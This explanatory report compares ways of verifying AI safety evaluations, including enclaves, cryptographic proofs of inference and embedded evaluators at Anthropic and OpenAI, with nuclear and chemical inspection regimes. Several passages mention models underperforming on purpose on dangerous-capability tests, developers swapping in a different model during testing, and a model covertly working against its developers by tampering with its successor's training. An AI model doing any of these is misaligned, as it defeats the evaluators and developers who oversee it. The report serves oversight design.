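Hiding the questions is also only a partial defence against cheating. It stops a developer from training a model to fail particular questions, but the developer might still train it to do badly on anything that looks like a test of dangerous skills. Petrie and colleagues call this a very difficult open problem. The devices might be able to verify that no such training took place, but doing so without revealing how the developer trains its models is also hard.

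### Proving an answer mathematically

A cryptographic proof can show that a particular model produced an answer, without anyone having to trust a chip. The developer first publishes a commitment to the model's weights. To answer a prompt, the model carries out billions of multiplications and additions. The developer encodes a record of this calculation in a form that spreads any error throughout the record, so checking a few random places will almost certainly find it. The proof contains the results of those checks, disguised so that they don't reveal the weights.

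*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposed bundling such proofs into a certificate for a model's score on a whole test. A zkSNARK is a short zero-knowledge proof that the verifier can check without further contact with the prover. The obstacle was the time needed to compute the proofs. Jin and colleagues cite a system that added as much as 15 minutes for a single token from a model with 13 billion weights. In February 2026, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* still described the best proofs as thousands of times slower than running the model.

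In November 2026 Anthropic and collaborators at several universities and companies released a prototype called FlashProve. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes it as a way for a provider to commit to a model and then prove that this model produced each response. The team tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion weights, of which about 17 billion are active for any one token. On a single Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, FlashProve proved about 110 tokens a second. The only previous system to produce such proofs for Maverick needed 14.3 hours per 1,000 tokens, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. If the hardware was comparable, FlashProve is more than 5,000 times faster.

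Proving an answer cryptographically still takes about 72 times the GPU time of producing it, or about 94 times when compared with a server at its busiest, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*. The provider also needs 39 minutes to commit to the model, but one commitment covers about 16 million requests. Each proof covers up to 1,024 tokens, is about 19 megabytes in size, and takes 17 seconds to check on an ordinary processor.

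A company could not afford to prove every answer it gives to customers, but an evaluator could afford to have a model's answers on a test proved. A test with 500 questions of 1,024 tokens each would take about 78 minutes to prove on one H100 and under two and a half hours to check. An inspector could also use proofs to spot-check a deployed model. FlashProve makes its proofs after the model has answered, so the inspector could wait for the answers and then choose which ones the company must prove. Proving one answer in a thousand would add about 7% to the company's computing bill.

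The cap of 1,024 tokens is more restrictive than the cost. It is enough for a multiple-choice question but much too short for a test in which a model spends hours trying to break into a network. *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) reports that the speed also depends on proving 24 requests together, because a single request is proved at only about 17 tokens a second.

The team used Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that the protocol is complete, sound and zero-knowledge, the same three requirements that Vavrek and colleagues set for warheads. *FlashProve-Next* (2026) notes that the Lean proof of secrecy so far covers single requests but not the faster batches. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic also warns that the paper, the Lean version and the running code may not match exactly and must be compared by hand. An inspector would therefore still have to authenticate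 the software, as with a warhead machine.

FlashProve also covers only a simplified case. It proves a version of the model with 4-bit whole-number weights, and it requires the model's structure to be public and the model to choose its words in a fixed, repeatable way. Commercial models usually have none of these features. *FlashProve-Next* aims to hide the structure as well and to handle the ordinary number formats that AI chips use. A rival system, *Sable* (2026), has proved sequences of 4,096 tokens, but it does not yet hide the weights, so it suits models that are already public.

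Faster proofs will not show whether a developer has fingerprinted the model it uses for its real work. A proof shows that an answer came from the weights behind a fingerprint, but a developer can fingerprint any weights. *FlashProve-Next* cites work showing that someone could fill much of an apparently large model with zeros or patterned numbers, so that it does far less computing than its published structure implies. A developer could also fingerprint a less dangerous model, prove every answer it gives on the test, and use a different model outside the test. This resembles the problem of confirming that the first warhead is genuine, and a proof is no better than an enclave at solving it.

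One advantage of a secure enclave is that it would let evaluators reuse their test questions. To make a cryptographic proof, the developer has to run the questions itself, so it sees them. It can't adapt the model it has already committed to, but it can train its next model on the questions, so evaluators who rely on proofs need new ones for every model.

### How much the results give away

Suppose an evaluator runs twenty tests and learns only whether the model passed or failed each. There are 2²⁰ possible sets of results, or about a million, so the evaluator learns at most 20 bits. They will usually learn less, because they can guess some of the results. If they were already 95% sure that the model would pass each test, they would learn about 6 bits on average. Reporting each score as a whole percentage would raise the maximum to about 133 bits.

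If the evaluator also gets the transcripts, it receives much more information. With 50 tasks in each of the 20 tests and 1,000 tokens written on each task, the transcripts total a million tokens. At four characters per token, that is about 4 megabytes, or 32 million bits. Much of the text is predictable, but the rest still carries far more than 20 bits of information.

Transcripts also reveal more than scores do, including how the model breaks a problem down, which tools it uses and where it gets stuck. They may show abilities that the test was not designed to measure, and the model's written reasoning may give clues to how the developer trained it. A rival could also train its own model on them, which is called distillation. Constantin notes that AI companies have accused competitors of doing this on a large scale this year.

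The 20-bit limit protects the developer even from a dishonest evaluator. In an enclave, the evaluator's secret test program handles the weights and could send out pieces of them disguised as results. A model with 8 billion weights of 4 bits each contains 32 billion bits, so copying it 20 bits at a time would take 1.6 billion rounds of testing. According to Rinberg, Anthropic uses similar reasoning to guard against theft, limiting how much data can leave its servers because weights are very large and text is small.

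However, counting bits does not measure how much each one matters. Whether a model can find unknown flaws in a widely used operating system is a single bit, but a rival government might value it more than a thousand pages of transcripts. The total number of bits revealed also grows with every new version and repeated test, as it does with warheads. The limit covers only the official results, so if a test stops early when the model succeeds, anyone who can time it learns something extra, as with the warhead machine that stopped after a fixed number of counts.

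### What a score leaves out

An evaluator who sees only a score cannot find out what caused a surprising result. In the Cambridge prototype, for example, the model answered 51.4% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, but the test program could not read roughly a tenth of its answers because they were not single letters as instructed. Of the readable answers, 57.4% were correct. If the danger threshold had been 55%, the model would have passed only because of how it formatted its answers. An evaluator with the transcripts would have noticed this in minutes.

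A low score has many other possible explanations. The model may have lacked the skill, refused to answer, run out of time, met a broken tool or underperformed on purpose. These call for different responses, and evaluators usually tell them apart by reading the transcripts and trying something else. Engineers on the first American plutonium machines had a similar problem with faults that appeared only in secure mode.

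Scher and Thiergart point out that good evaluations often require more than fixed questions. An evaluator may need to retrain the model to bring out a hidden ability, or to examine its internal workings. An enclave could allow this in principle, but the two sides would have to agree in advance on what code the evaluator may run and what the evaluator may learn from it, which is hard to do for unexpected findings.

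Some partial remedies are easy to add. The enclave could also report how many answers were refusals, how many were unreadable and how many hit the time limit, with each count releasing a few more bits. The two sides could prepare follow-up tests for the most likely surprises and seal them in the enclave with the original tests. For anything that cannot be automated, Petrie and colleagues suggest that a representative of the inspecting side read the records in a controlled room and leave with only what they can remember.

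The representative might eventually be an AI. Scher and Thiergart imagine an "evaluations bot", trusted by both sides, that would experiment freely on the secret model and report only its conclusion. The idea is attractive because it would combine an information barrier with an evaluator that can follow up on what it finds. But the two sides would first have to verify that the bot was honest, competent and hard to manipulate, which would raise many of the same problems as testing the original model.

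### Who vouches for the chip

An attestation is only as reliable as the key that signs it. Anyone who extracts the key from a chip can sign a statement that a model passed a test that never took place. The chip's maker can do the same if it keeps a copy of the key or can issue new ones, and so can a government with power over the maker. Evaluators who accept an attestation are therefore trusting the chip's maker, a company they may never have dealt with.

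The hardware companies Miller names, Intel, AMD and Nvidia, are all American. A Chinese inspector would have little reason to trust their assurances about an American model, and a Chinese developer might not want to load its model's weights onto their chips. A chipmaker may also have a stake in the result. Nvidia has invested in SSI, so if SSI's model were tested on Nvidia hardware, one of SSI's shareholders would be vouching for the test.

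Researchers have also found flaws in enclaves, and Schnabl and colleagues list several kinds. These let an attacker infer secrets from side effects of the computation, disrupt the protected software, or give the processor false information about where its memory is. Makers can often fix a flaw with an update, and evaluators can refuse any enclave that lacks it, because an attestation identifies the software version. But an update cannot recover leaked weights or remove doubt about results that the chip signed before the update.

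Physical attacks are especially worrying here because the developer may own the machine and control the building. Customers mainly use enclaves to protect data from a cloud company's staff or from hackers, and a government with a laboratory and plenty of time is a much stronger opponent. Nvidia's declared protection for the H100 excludes sophisticated physical attacks, as noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* notes. Jin and colleagues set aside attacks on enclaves. Scher and Thiergart are unsure whether existing chips could withstand attacks by a state, and warn that if they can't, replacing them could take several years.

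Even an intact enclave protects only what happens inside it. Miller describes a recent campaign in which a security researcher sent AI providers prompts containing fake secrets to see whether anyone would use them. A service that passes prompts on to providers then disconnected three providers, one of which apparently runs models only in enclaves. The sample is tiny, and the leak may have come from software outside the enclave, but a developer would want to know about it before loading its weights.

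Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several makers' chips, so that each party can choose whose attestation to trust. This makes the result more trustworthy but the secrets less safe. Suppose each of three makers' enclaves independently has a 10% chance of a serious flaw. The chance that all three could give a false result is 0.1%, but the chance that at least one could leak the weights is 27%. The Warhead Passport, with its American and Russian fingerprints, involves the same tradeoff.

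Taking apart randomly chosen copies, as in nuclear verification, could expose a chip altered after manufacture, but a design flaw would be present in every copy, hidden among billions of transistors. Until there are chips that both sides trust, Scher and Thiergart suggest a less technical alternative, in which inspectors work with the model in a heavily guarded data centre that both sides trust. The developer would then also have to protect its secrets from the inspectors.

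## Managed access to sensitive nuclear and chemical sites

Inspectors who enter a guarded building will see things unrelated to their question. Under managed access, the host may limit what they see by covering equipment, switching off screens, fixing the route and escorting them everywhere. In return, the host must let them answer their question or offer them another way to answer it.

*The Protection of Confidential Information under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greco, 1991) explains how two treaties from the end of the Cold War applied this bargain to single objects. Under the INF Treaty, a host that kept an object covered had to show that it was not a banned missile, which it could do by lifting part of the cover or letting the inspectors measure or weigh the object. The treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe limited tanks, artillery and aircraft. Escorts could refuse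 to open any container less than two metres long, wide or high, which would be too small for most of these weapons. They could also keep inspectors away from "sensitive points", but they had to say whether any limited weapons were there. The INF rule was stronger because it gave the inspectors some evidence, while at a sensitive point they might get only the host's word.

### Article 7 of the Additional Protocol

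The IAEA's Additional Protocol makes the bargain a general rule for nuclear sites. It was in force in 144 states at the end of 2025, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2026), which reprints the model text. What inspectors may do, and how far the host may offer a substitute, depends on the place:

| Place | What inspectors may do | If the host cannot let them in |
|---|---|---|
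| Any place on a nuclear site | Look around, measure radiation, collect dust and other traces, attach seals | No substitute allowed |
| Other declared places, such as a workshop that makes centrifuge parts | Look around, measure radiation, collect traces, read production and shipping records | Host must try to satisfy the agency by other means |
| Anywhere else the agency names | Collect traces, then look and measure if these do not settle the question | Host must offer nearby places or other means |

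The agency must normally give at least 24 hours' notice. If its inspectors are already visiting a site and want to see another building there, two hours' notice is enough, or less in exceptional circumstances. The notice must be in writing and state the reasons for the visit and what the inspectors will do. If the agency has found an inconsistency, it must first let the state explain, unless waiting would defeat the purpose of the visit. The state's representatives may accompany the inspectors but must not delay them.

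Article 7 lets a state ask for managed access to stop the spread of information that would help someone make nuclear weapons, to meet safety or security requirements, or to protect commercial secrets. The agency must agree to some arrangement, but that arrangement must not prevent it from providing "credible assurance of the absence of undeclared nuclear materials and activities". Military secrecy in general is not one of the grounds. The United States, which as a recognised nuclear power did not have to accept inspections at all, added a separate national security exclusion to its own protocol.

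The article does not define "credible", so the two sides have to work out in each case how much the host can hide. *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities* (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009) describes what happens if the host hides too much. The agency reports that it could not meet its objective, and the matter may go to its Board of Governors, a group of member states that oversees its work. Usually the inspectors come back after the two sides have clarified the limits, and the prospect of another inspection gives the host some reason to hide less.

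Durst and colleagues tell designers that the areas of a plant that will need managed access must be identified in advance. The protocol only says that the state may do this, but the advice is sensible because two hours is little time to conceal sensitive information in a large plant. They suggest building the plant so that inspectors can walk through at any time without seeing anything sensitive, for example by shielding the displays that show how the process is running.

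### Unannounced visits to centrifuge halls

The best-developed nuclear example, managed access to gas centrifuge plants, is older than the protocol. A gas centrifuge spins uranium gas at high speed to concentrate uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Each centrifuge enriches the uranium only slightly, so plants pipe many together into a cascade. Most reactors need uranium with 3% to 5% uranium-235, and bombs typically use about 90%, but the same machines can make both. Boyer (2014), in *Safeguards at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants*, calculates that enriching uranium to 3.5% takes 63% of the work needed to reach 90%.

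Inspectors therefore want to look inside the cascade halls, but plant owners have good reason to keep them out, because centrifuge designs are valuable to competitors and to countries that want a bomb. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had worked for a Dutch supplier, took European centrifuge designs to Pakistan and used them in its weapons programme.

The conflict came to a head at Almelo, an enrichment plant in the Netherlands. In PNNL's *Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*, a former IAEA official recalls that inspectors asked to enter the enrichment hall and were refused. Working only outside the hall, they could not give any assurance that the plant was not enriching uranium to higher levels. Disputes over access had delayed a standard safeguards approach for more than a decade, according to *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017).

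The project began in November 1980, according to *Safeguards Approach for Gas Centrifuge Type Enrichment Plants* (Menzel, 1984). It included the IAEA, Euratom (the European nuclear agency) and six countries that had centrifuge technology: Britain, West Germany, the Netherlands, the United States, Japan and Australia. The first three countries jointly owned the company that ran Almelo, but by late 1981, Walker found, Britain and West Germany feared that the Dutch would make their own deal with the inspectors.

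In February 1983, the participants settled on "limited frequency unannounced access". *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards at centrifuge enrichment cascades* says they thought it should apply equally to every country with the technology. Equal treatment mattered commercially because no company wanted to open its halls while its competitors' stayed closed. Baker's review of nuclear negotiations likewise lists national competitiveness and impartial treatment among the pressures on negotiators.

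A visit works as follows.

1. The inspectors tell the national authorities that they want to enter the cascade hall, at a time that the host cannot predict. They must get in within two hours.
2. They take out an album of reference photographs. It stays at the plant in a container that both the agency and the national authorities have sealed, so neither can open it secretly.
3. They walk through the hall and compare it with the photographs. They look for new equipment for putting uranium in or taking it out, and for pipes that link cascades one after another to reach higher enrichment.
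4. They measure gamma rays from the pipes to check the enrichment of the gas inside, and wipe surfaces to collect particles for laboratory analysis.

Casings hide the centrifuges' rotors and bearings from inspectors. The agency's rules also mention taking gas samples from the hall, but Durst and colleagues say that plants seldom allow this, so inspectors take samples elsewhere. Hosts generally do not permit surveillance cameras in the hall either.

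This compromise works because the evidence and the secret are in different places. To make bomb material, the host would normally have to change the pipes or how gas flows through them, and inspectors can look at the pipes without learning how the centrifuge rotors work. The photographs are sensitive, but the inspectors need them only while they are in the hall. Inspectors of an AI data centre might similarly be able to count chips, trace the cables between them and read the power meters without seeing any model weights. Baker expects that some chip users would still object to having inspectors near their secrets, but points out that states accepted this in the nuclear case.

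The number of visits limits what inspectors can detect. Durst and colleagues give a range of 4 to 14 visits a year, and Boyer gives 4 to 12 for smaller plants. Boyer modelled a host that secretly used Iran's Natanz plant to turn its low-enriched uranium into enough material for one bomb, which took 117 days. If visits came entirely at random, 12 a year would give a 98% chance of at least one visit in that time, and 4 a year would give 72%. A larger or better plant would need less time, and if it could finish in a month, the chances would fall to 63% and 28%. Traces on the equipment might still expose the host later, but perhaps only after the host had the material.

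The visits are also meant mainly to detect the production of highly enriched uranium. A host could run undeclared uranium through an unmodified cascade, where the pipes would look normal, and make more reactor-grade material than it declared. A secret plant could then enrich that material further. Boyer lists such undeclared uranium as a gap that safeguards specialists wanted to close.

### Brazil's panels

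Brazil, which was not part of the Hexapartite project, had the same dispute with the IAEA twenty years later. Its navy had developed centrifuges for a new enrichment plant at Resende, near Rio de Janeiro. In 2004 Brazil put panels around the machines and refused to let inspectors see them, saying it had to protect its technology from industrial espionage. Some outside experts suspected it was hiding how much of the design came from European centrifuges.

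The two sides reached a settlement late that year, and the plant began operating in 2006. Brazil kept the centrifuges out of sight but gave the inspectors a better view of the pipes, valves and connections around them, following the logic of the Hexapartite visits. American officials worried that the settlement would lead Iran to demand similar treatment. Brazil accepted this limited access at one plant, but it has not signed an Additional Protocol, which would give inspectors wider rights.

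Companies raised similar objections in other countries, and governments met some of them by not handing documents over to the IAEA. Under American rules, a company can ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) not to physically send sensitive information to the IAEA. The NRC weighs the possible harm to the company against the country's promise to cooperate with inspections.

### Counting warheads under covers

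Managed access also let American and Russian inspectors count each other's warheads without seeing their shape. START I's 74-page inspection protocol set out how to do this, according to *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026). New START used a similar procedure.

1. When inspectors arrived at a missile base, the host told them how many warheads were on each missile there.
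2. The inspectors picked one missile.
3. Out of their sight, the host exposed the warheads on top of the missile and put a separate cover, often of soft fabric, over each one. It could also cover the platform that held them.
4. The inspectors looked at the covered objects, counted them and compared the total with what the host had told them.
5. If the host said that one of the objects was not nuclear, the inspectors could check it with a neutron detector.

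The covers had to hide each warhead's exact shape without making the warheads hard to count. In 2005, the US State Department complained that Russian covers, and the way Russia fitted them, had sometimes prevented American inspectors from confirming the number of warheads during START I inspections.

Because the treaty set an upper limit on warheads, inspectors did not need proof that the warheads were real. A host that wanted to cheat would try to hide warheads, since a fake would count against its own allowance. The upper limit also allowed a simple neutron test, which checked only that an object was not nuclear. A detector that picks up nothing unusual reveals no weapon secrets. Fabric covers would not be enough under a treaty to dismantle warheads, because the host could benefit from presenting a fake.

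Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons. If a host had put extra warheads on one missile in ten, ten random checks would have had a 65% chance of finding at least one of those missiles. That may have been enough to deter a government that had little to gain from a few extra warheads.

### An inspection at a chemical plant

Managed access has been used far more at chemical plants than at warhead bases. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemicals that were made as weapons and have little other use. Schedule 2 covers toxic chemicals and ingredients with limited commercial use, and Schedule 3 covers former weapons and ingredients that industry uses in large amounts. Inspectors can also visit plants that make large amounts of other organic chemicals.

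Greco describes how Western chemical industry associations supported the planned treaty in principle but insisted on protection for their business secrets. They met the negotiators regularly in Geneva, and governments held trial inspections to find out what confidential information might leak. The companies therefore helped write the rules they later had to follow.

The UK government's *Your company and the Chemical Weapons Convention* and its American equivalent, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *CWC Industry Inspection Preparation Handbook*, explain what a company should expect. An inspection of a Schedule 2 plant goes roughly like this.

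The inspectors give at least 48 hours' notice. The company uses this time to gather records and identify its confidential business information. In the United States, identifying it is entirely the company's responsibility, and government escorts do not protect information that nobody has pointed out to them. If an American company refuses to let the inspectors in, the government asks for a warrant.

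Government escorts meet the inspectors, usually two to four people, at the airport. They check the inspectors' written instructions and compare their equipment with an approved list.

**Briefing.** The company explains what the plant makes, where everything is and which areas are sensitive. This can take up to three hours, although the UK government says one hour is usually enough. Inspectors often know very little about the plant beforehand, so a good briefing can shorten the visit.

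After the two sides agree on a plan, the inspectors tour the plant. They follow the pipes and examine the outside of the reaction vessels. They may also ask to see the waste treatment area, the laboratories and the first-aid room, where unusual medicines or safety equipment might suggest work with something very poisonous.

Inspectors check that the quantities in the plant's records add up. Suppose the plant began the year with 5 tonnes of a chemical, made 40 and bought 10. It used 30 tonnes and sold 18, so it should have 7 left. If the tank holds 6, the company has to explain the missing tonne.

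The inspectors have up to 24 hours to draft their findings. The company can ask them to correct errors or remove sensitive details. The British escorts then make sure the inspectors have erased their computers' hard drives and are taking only what the company has agreed to. The final report usually follows within two weeks.

During the tour, the company can put away papers, cover equipment, log off computers and limit how many inspectors enter a room. It can also use "random selective access", in which the inspectors choose one building, filing cabinet or set of documents and the company opens only that, blacking out unrelated secrets in any documents. Because the company does not know what the inspectors will choose, it would have to clean up everything to hide a violation. The random choice of detectors in the Princeton warhead protocol has the same purpose.

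The inspectors also occasionally take samples. Plant staff collect them while the inspectors watch, and the analysis normally takes place on site. The inspectors can run their instrument in a "blinded" mode, which reports whether a sample contains chemicals on the treaty's lists without identifying any others. This is a working information barrier, and it avoids the main difficulty of the warhead machines because those lists are public.

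The American and British governments differ somewhat on how much a company should hide. The American handbook suggests planning routes around sensitive areas, or leaving equipment in place and not drawing attention to it. The UK government advises companies to use such measures sparingly, because inspectors become suspicious and ask more questions when a company routinely hides things. The British advice seems better for a company with nothing to hide, since a short explanation may be less trouble than a longer inspection.

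If a company's missing records or locked doors prevent inspectors from reaching a conclusion, the inspectors can report an "uncertainty". Other governments may take this to mean that the country has broken the treaty, and a British company that caused the uncertainty could be prosecuted. Such findings are very rare. Britain has about ten inspections a year, and its government says that most end without unresolved issues. This record suggests that the procedure is practical, but it doesn't show how well inspectors would detect carefully falsified records.

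An inspector could use random selective access to check whether an AI company followed its own safety rules. The inspector might pick five model releases from a numbered list, and the company would show the test reports and approvals for those five with trade secrets blacked out. A chemical plant's false figures are hard to keep consistent because its deliveries also appear in the records of its suppliers and customers. An AI company, by contrast, could write a missing test report just before the inspection, unless it had handed over a digital fingerprint of each report when the report was made.

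### How well inspectors have kept secrets

Hosts accept inspectors partly because the inspectors promise confidentiality. IAEA staff must not reveal industrial secrets they learn at work, and the director general can discipline those who mishandle confidential information. The Additional Protocol also requires the agency to maintain a strict system for protecting secrets, which the agency's board reviews periodically. A state can also reject individual inspectors.

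Greco wrote in 1991 that there had been few cases of alleged misconduct by the agency's staff in its first few decades, and that none was very significant. He thought the greater danger was too much secrecy, because other countries will not trust an inspection system if they never learn what it finds.

That favourable judgement is now badly out of date. The agency's confidential reports on Iran regularly reach journalists. In December 2020, Reuters obtained one about new centrifuges at Natanz, and Iran's ambassador protested (Press TV, *Iran urges IAEA to ensure confidentiality of safeguards info after report leaked*, 2020). Iran's Permanent Mission also complained formally, in *Legal Responsibilities of the Agency to Protect Confidential Information*, that Western media were publishing such reports before the board had met to discuss them. The agency sends these reports to its member states,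 so a leak need not come from an inspector. The reports typically include amounts of uranium and numbers of centrifuges, but no drawings of the machines.

Iran has since made the more serious accusation that confidentiality breaches at the IAEA exposed information that others used to sabotage its nuclear facilities, according to *Iran warns IAEA confidentiality breaches enabled nuclear sabotage* (2026), a report by the Iranian state news agency IRNA. This is an allegation by one side in a bitter dispute, and the saboteurs may not have needed information from the IAEA. Israel, for example, stole a large archive of Iranian nuclear documents in 2018.

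Secrets have also leaked from inspectors to the states they inspect. Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's director general, said in June 2025 that the Iranian authorities had obtained confidential agency documents some years earlier. A host that reads such documents may learn what the inspectors suspect and prepare its answers. An AI developer that obtained an evaluator's private notes would have the same advantage.

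### When the host stops cooperating

Iran signed an Additional Protocol in 2003 but never brought it into force. It applied the protocol voluntarily for a time, and again from 2016 under its nuclear deal with the United States and other powers. Even then, access depended on Iran's consent. In 2020 the agency asked to visit two places where it suspected past nuclear work, and Iran refused. In June the board voted to call on Iran to let the inspectors in, its first vote on such a matter in almost ten years, according to Russia in Global Affairs. Iran replied that the agency had to give proper reasons and that papers based on fabricated intelligence did not count. The protocol requires reasons but sets no standard for the evidence behind them. Iran admitted the inspectors that August, after months of delay.

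In February 2021 Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol. Under a temporary arrangement, the International Atomic Energy Agency's cameras kept running, but Iran held the recordings and promised to hand them over if the United States lifted its sanctions. The sanctions stayed, so the agency did not get the recordings. Iran removed the cameras in June 2022, and in 2023 it excluded several of the agency's most experienced enrichment specialists by using its right to reject inspectors. That right exists to protect the host from spies, but a host can also use it to keep out the most capable inspectors.

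Inspectors lost most of their remaining access in June 2025, when Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites. Iran passed a law suspending cooperation with the agency, and the inspectors left the country in early July. Some returned in late August to watch the refuelling of the power reactor at Bushehr. In September Iran and the agency agreed in Cairo on steps towards resuming inspections. By November the inspectors had made about a dozen visits to undamaged facilities but none to the bombed enrichment plants. The agency's board then demanded information about Iran's uranium, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement over.

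Before the attacks, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for roughly ten bombs if it were enriched further. The agency could no longer confirm where the material was. Even if inspectors return, they may not be able to account for everything that happened in the meantime.

Managed access offers little help with a dispute like this. After the bombing, the inspectors mainly wanted to know where the uranium was, and Iran had reason to hide its location from countries that might attack again. Covers and fixed routes cannot protect the very information that inspectors need to learn.

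The IAEA also cannot force its way in. It can report that it has lost access, and its board can refer the matter to the United Nations Security Council, but a determined host can still refuse access for a long time. North Korea has refused IAEA monitoring since 2002, and in September 2022 the agency reported that it had not had access to any location there since April 2009, according to Hiroshima for Peace.

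## Outside evaluators working inside AI companies

In the autumn of 2026, two leading AI developers invited outside evaluators to work inside their companies. This is the closest thing AI has to managed access, although no treaty requires AI companies to admit inspectors. An embedded evaluator can read internal records, question staff and follow up a surprising result, none of which is possible with a fixed test in a sealed enclave. In return, the company bars the evaluator from some subjects and has a say in what the evaluator publishes.

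Evaluators wanted to work inside AI companies because external access showed them too little. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, note that companies often give evaluators limited access to a model, limited information and little time. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining the word, just as Article 7 of the Additional Protocol leaves "credible" undefined.

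Until recently, outsiders also often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a company may use a model internally long before releasing it. In that time, a model that worked against its developers could do harm, for example by tampering with its successor's training. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of the model. The argument is strongest for a company like SSI, which might never have released a model for outsiders to test.

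### Anthropic's terms for METR

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff received company equipment and workspace. A Japanese account, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), describes their access as roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Anthropic encourages its employees to talk to the six as they would to colleagues working on the same risks.

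Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company wants to answer publicly for its decisions, but that some of the relevant information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people. The company therefore shows the information to evaluators, who publish their conclusions and reasoning. METR's staff in effect serve as an information barrier. The American physicist who stood in for a machine in the 2008 warhead exercise had a similar role, which was acceptable in that case because the two governments were allies.

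Anthropic withholds a few kinds of information even from METR, including customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture (internal structure) of its models. It withholds architecture because METR also works with Anthropic's competitors, and because it considers architecture easy to leak and seldom relevant to risk. The casings in a centrifuge hall similarly hide the machines' internal design from inspectors. If a model's architecture turns out to be relevant, Anthropic staff can share it with explicit approval.

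METR has the highest of three levels of access, as 春夏冬 sets out:

| Level | What the evaluator sees | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Whatever Anthropic chooses to provide for a narrow question | Only what Anthropic approves |
| 2 | More than at level 1 | Anything, except that Anthropic can require redactions of agreed kinds |
| 3 (METR) | About as much as an employee | Same as level 2 |

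Anthropic cannot block a report at the upper two levels. It can remove only certain kinds of information, such as confidential intellectual property that a report reproduces directly, but it has the final say on whether a passage qualifies. METR can say publicly how much access it had, so readers depend on METR to tell them if something important is missing.

METR also has to keep secrets from some of its own staff. The six METR staff work separately from the rest of the organisation, including colleagues who have other projects with Anthropic. METR (2026) describes six levels of internal confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename.

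### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September to match Anthropic's pledge of employee-level access. In November the company announced agreements with four organisations, in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each has a narrower task than METR has at Anthropic:

| Assessor | Task | Scale |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
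| Goodfire | Study what happens inside models during training | A team of specialists in models' internal workings |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests may have missed | One training run, OpenAI's largest of its kind |
| Transluce | Judge how well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks and a handful of models |

METR can set its own priorities within the training run and has provisionally agreed to also test OpenAI's monitoring. Goodfire's findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though it will publish some of them. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) says this looks much like contract work.

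OpenAI can ask Apollo Research's assessors to redact confidential information and delay publication. Apollo says the redactions may cover evidence behind its conclusions, but OpenAI cannot demand them simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how the redactions affect readers' ability to judge its work, a right that its paper *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls an essential part of the deal.

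Employees' statements get extra protection. Apollo can publish something it learned in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule guards against gossip and misunderstanding. But if an employee privately warned Apollo about a danger and no record supported the warning, OpenAI could keep the details out of the report.

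Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has published the terms of its access to OpenAI in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. From early December, its staff can study several models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and read the models' unedited written reasoning. They can request more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it and approves each member of the team. Transluce will report which requests OpenAI granted or refused, and describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's.

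The most serious restriction is that Transluce cannot publish anything about internal-only models. It can include those findings in the full version of its report, which goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The findings will therefore reach people responsible for oversight, but those people are part of OpenAI. Under a similar rule, an evaluator at SSI could not publish any findings until the company released a model.

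Mowshowitz welcomes OpenAI's voluntary agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's promise. The published terms support this argument. For instance, METR's task at OpenAI covers a single training run, so its findings will not show whether a different run went wrong. Transluce expects broader access in early 2027, but the details are not yet settled.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

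OpenAI's assessors have only just started, so the main test case is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wanted to know how much faster Anthropic was improving its models than before, and how much of the change came from AI helping to develop AI. If AI greatly speeds up its own development, companies and governments have less time to find problems with one model before the next arrives. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, raised the same concern in September and called on the industry to slow down.

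METR's work with Anthropic ran for about 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR received benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal measurements from training, and interviewed the researchers who could explain them. METR also learned when each model became available to most employees. That date is valuable because employees can have access to a model for some time before its public release, and some models are never released. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, but METR got more access than it had expected.

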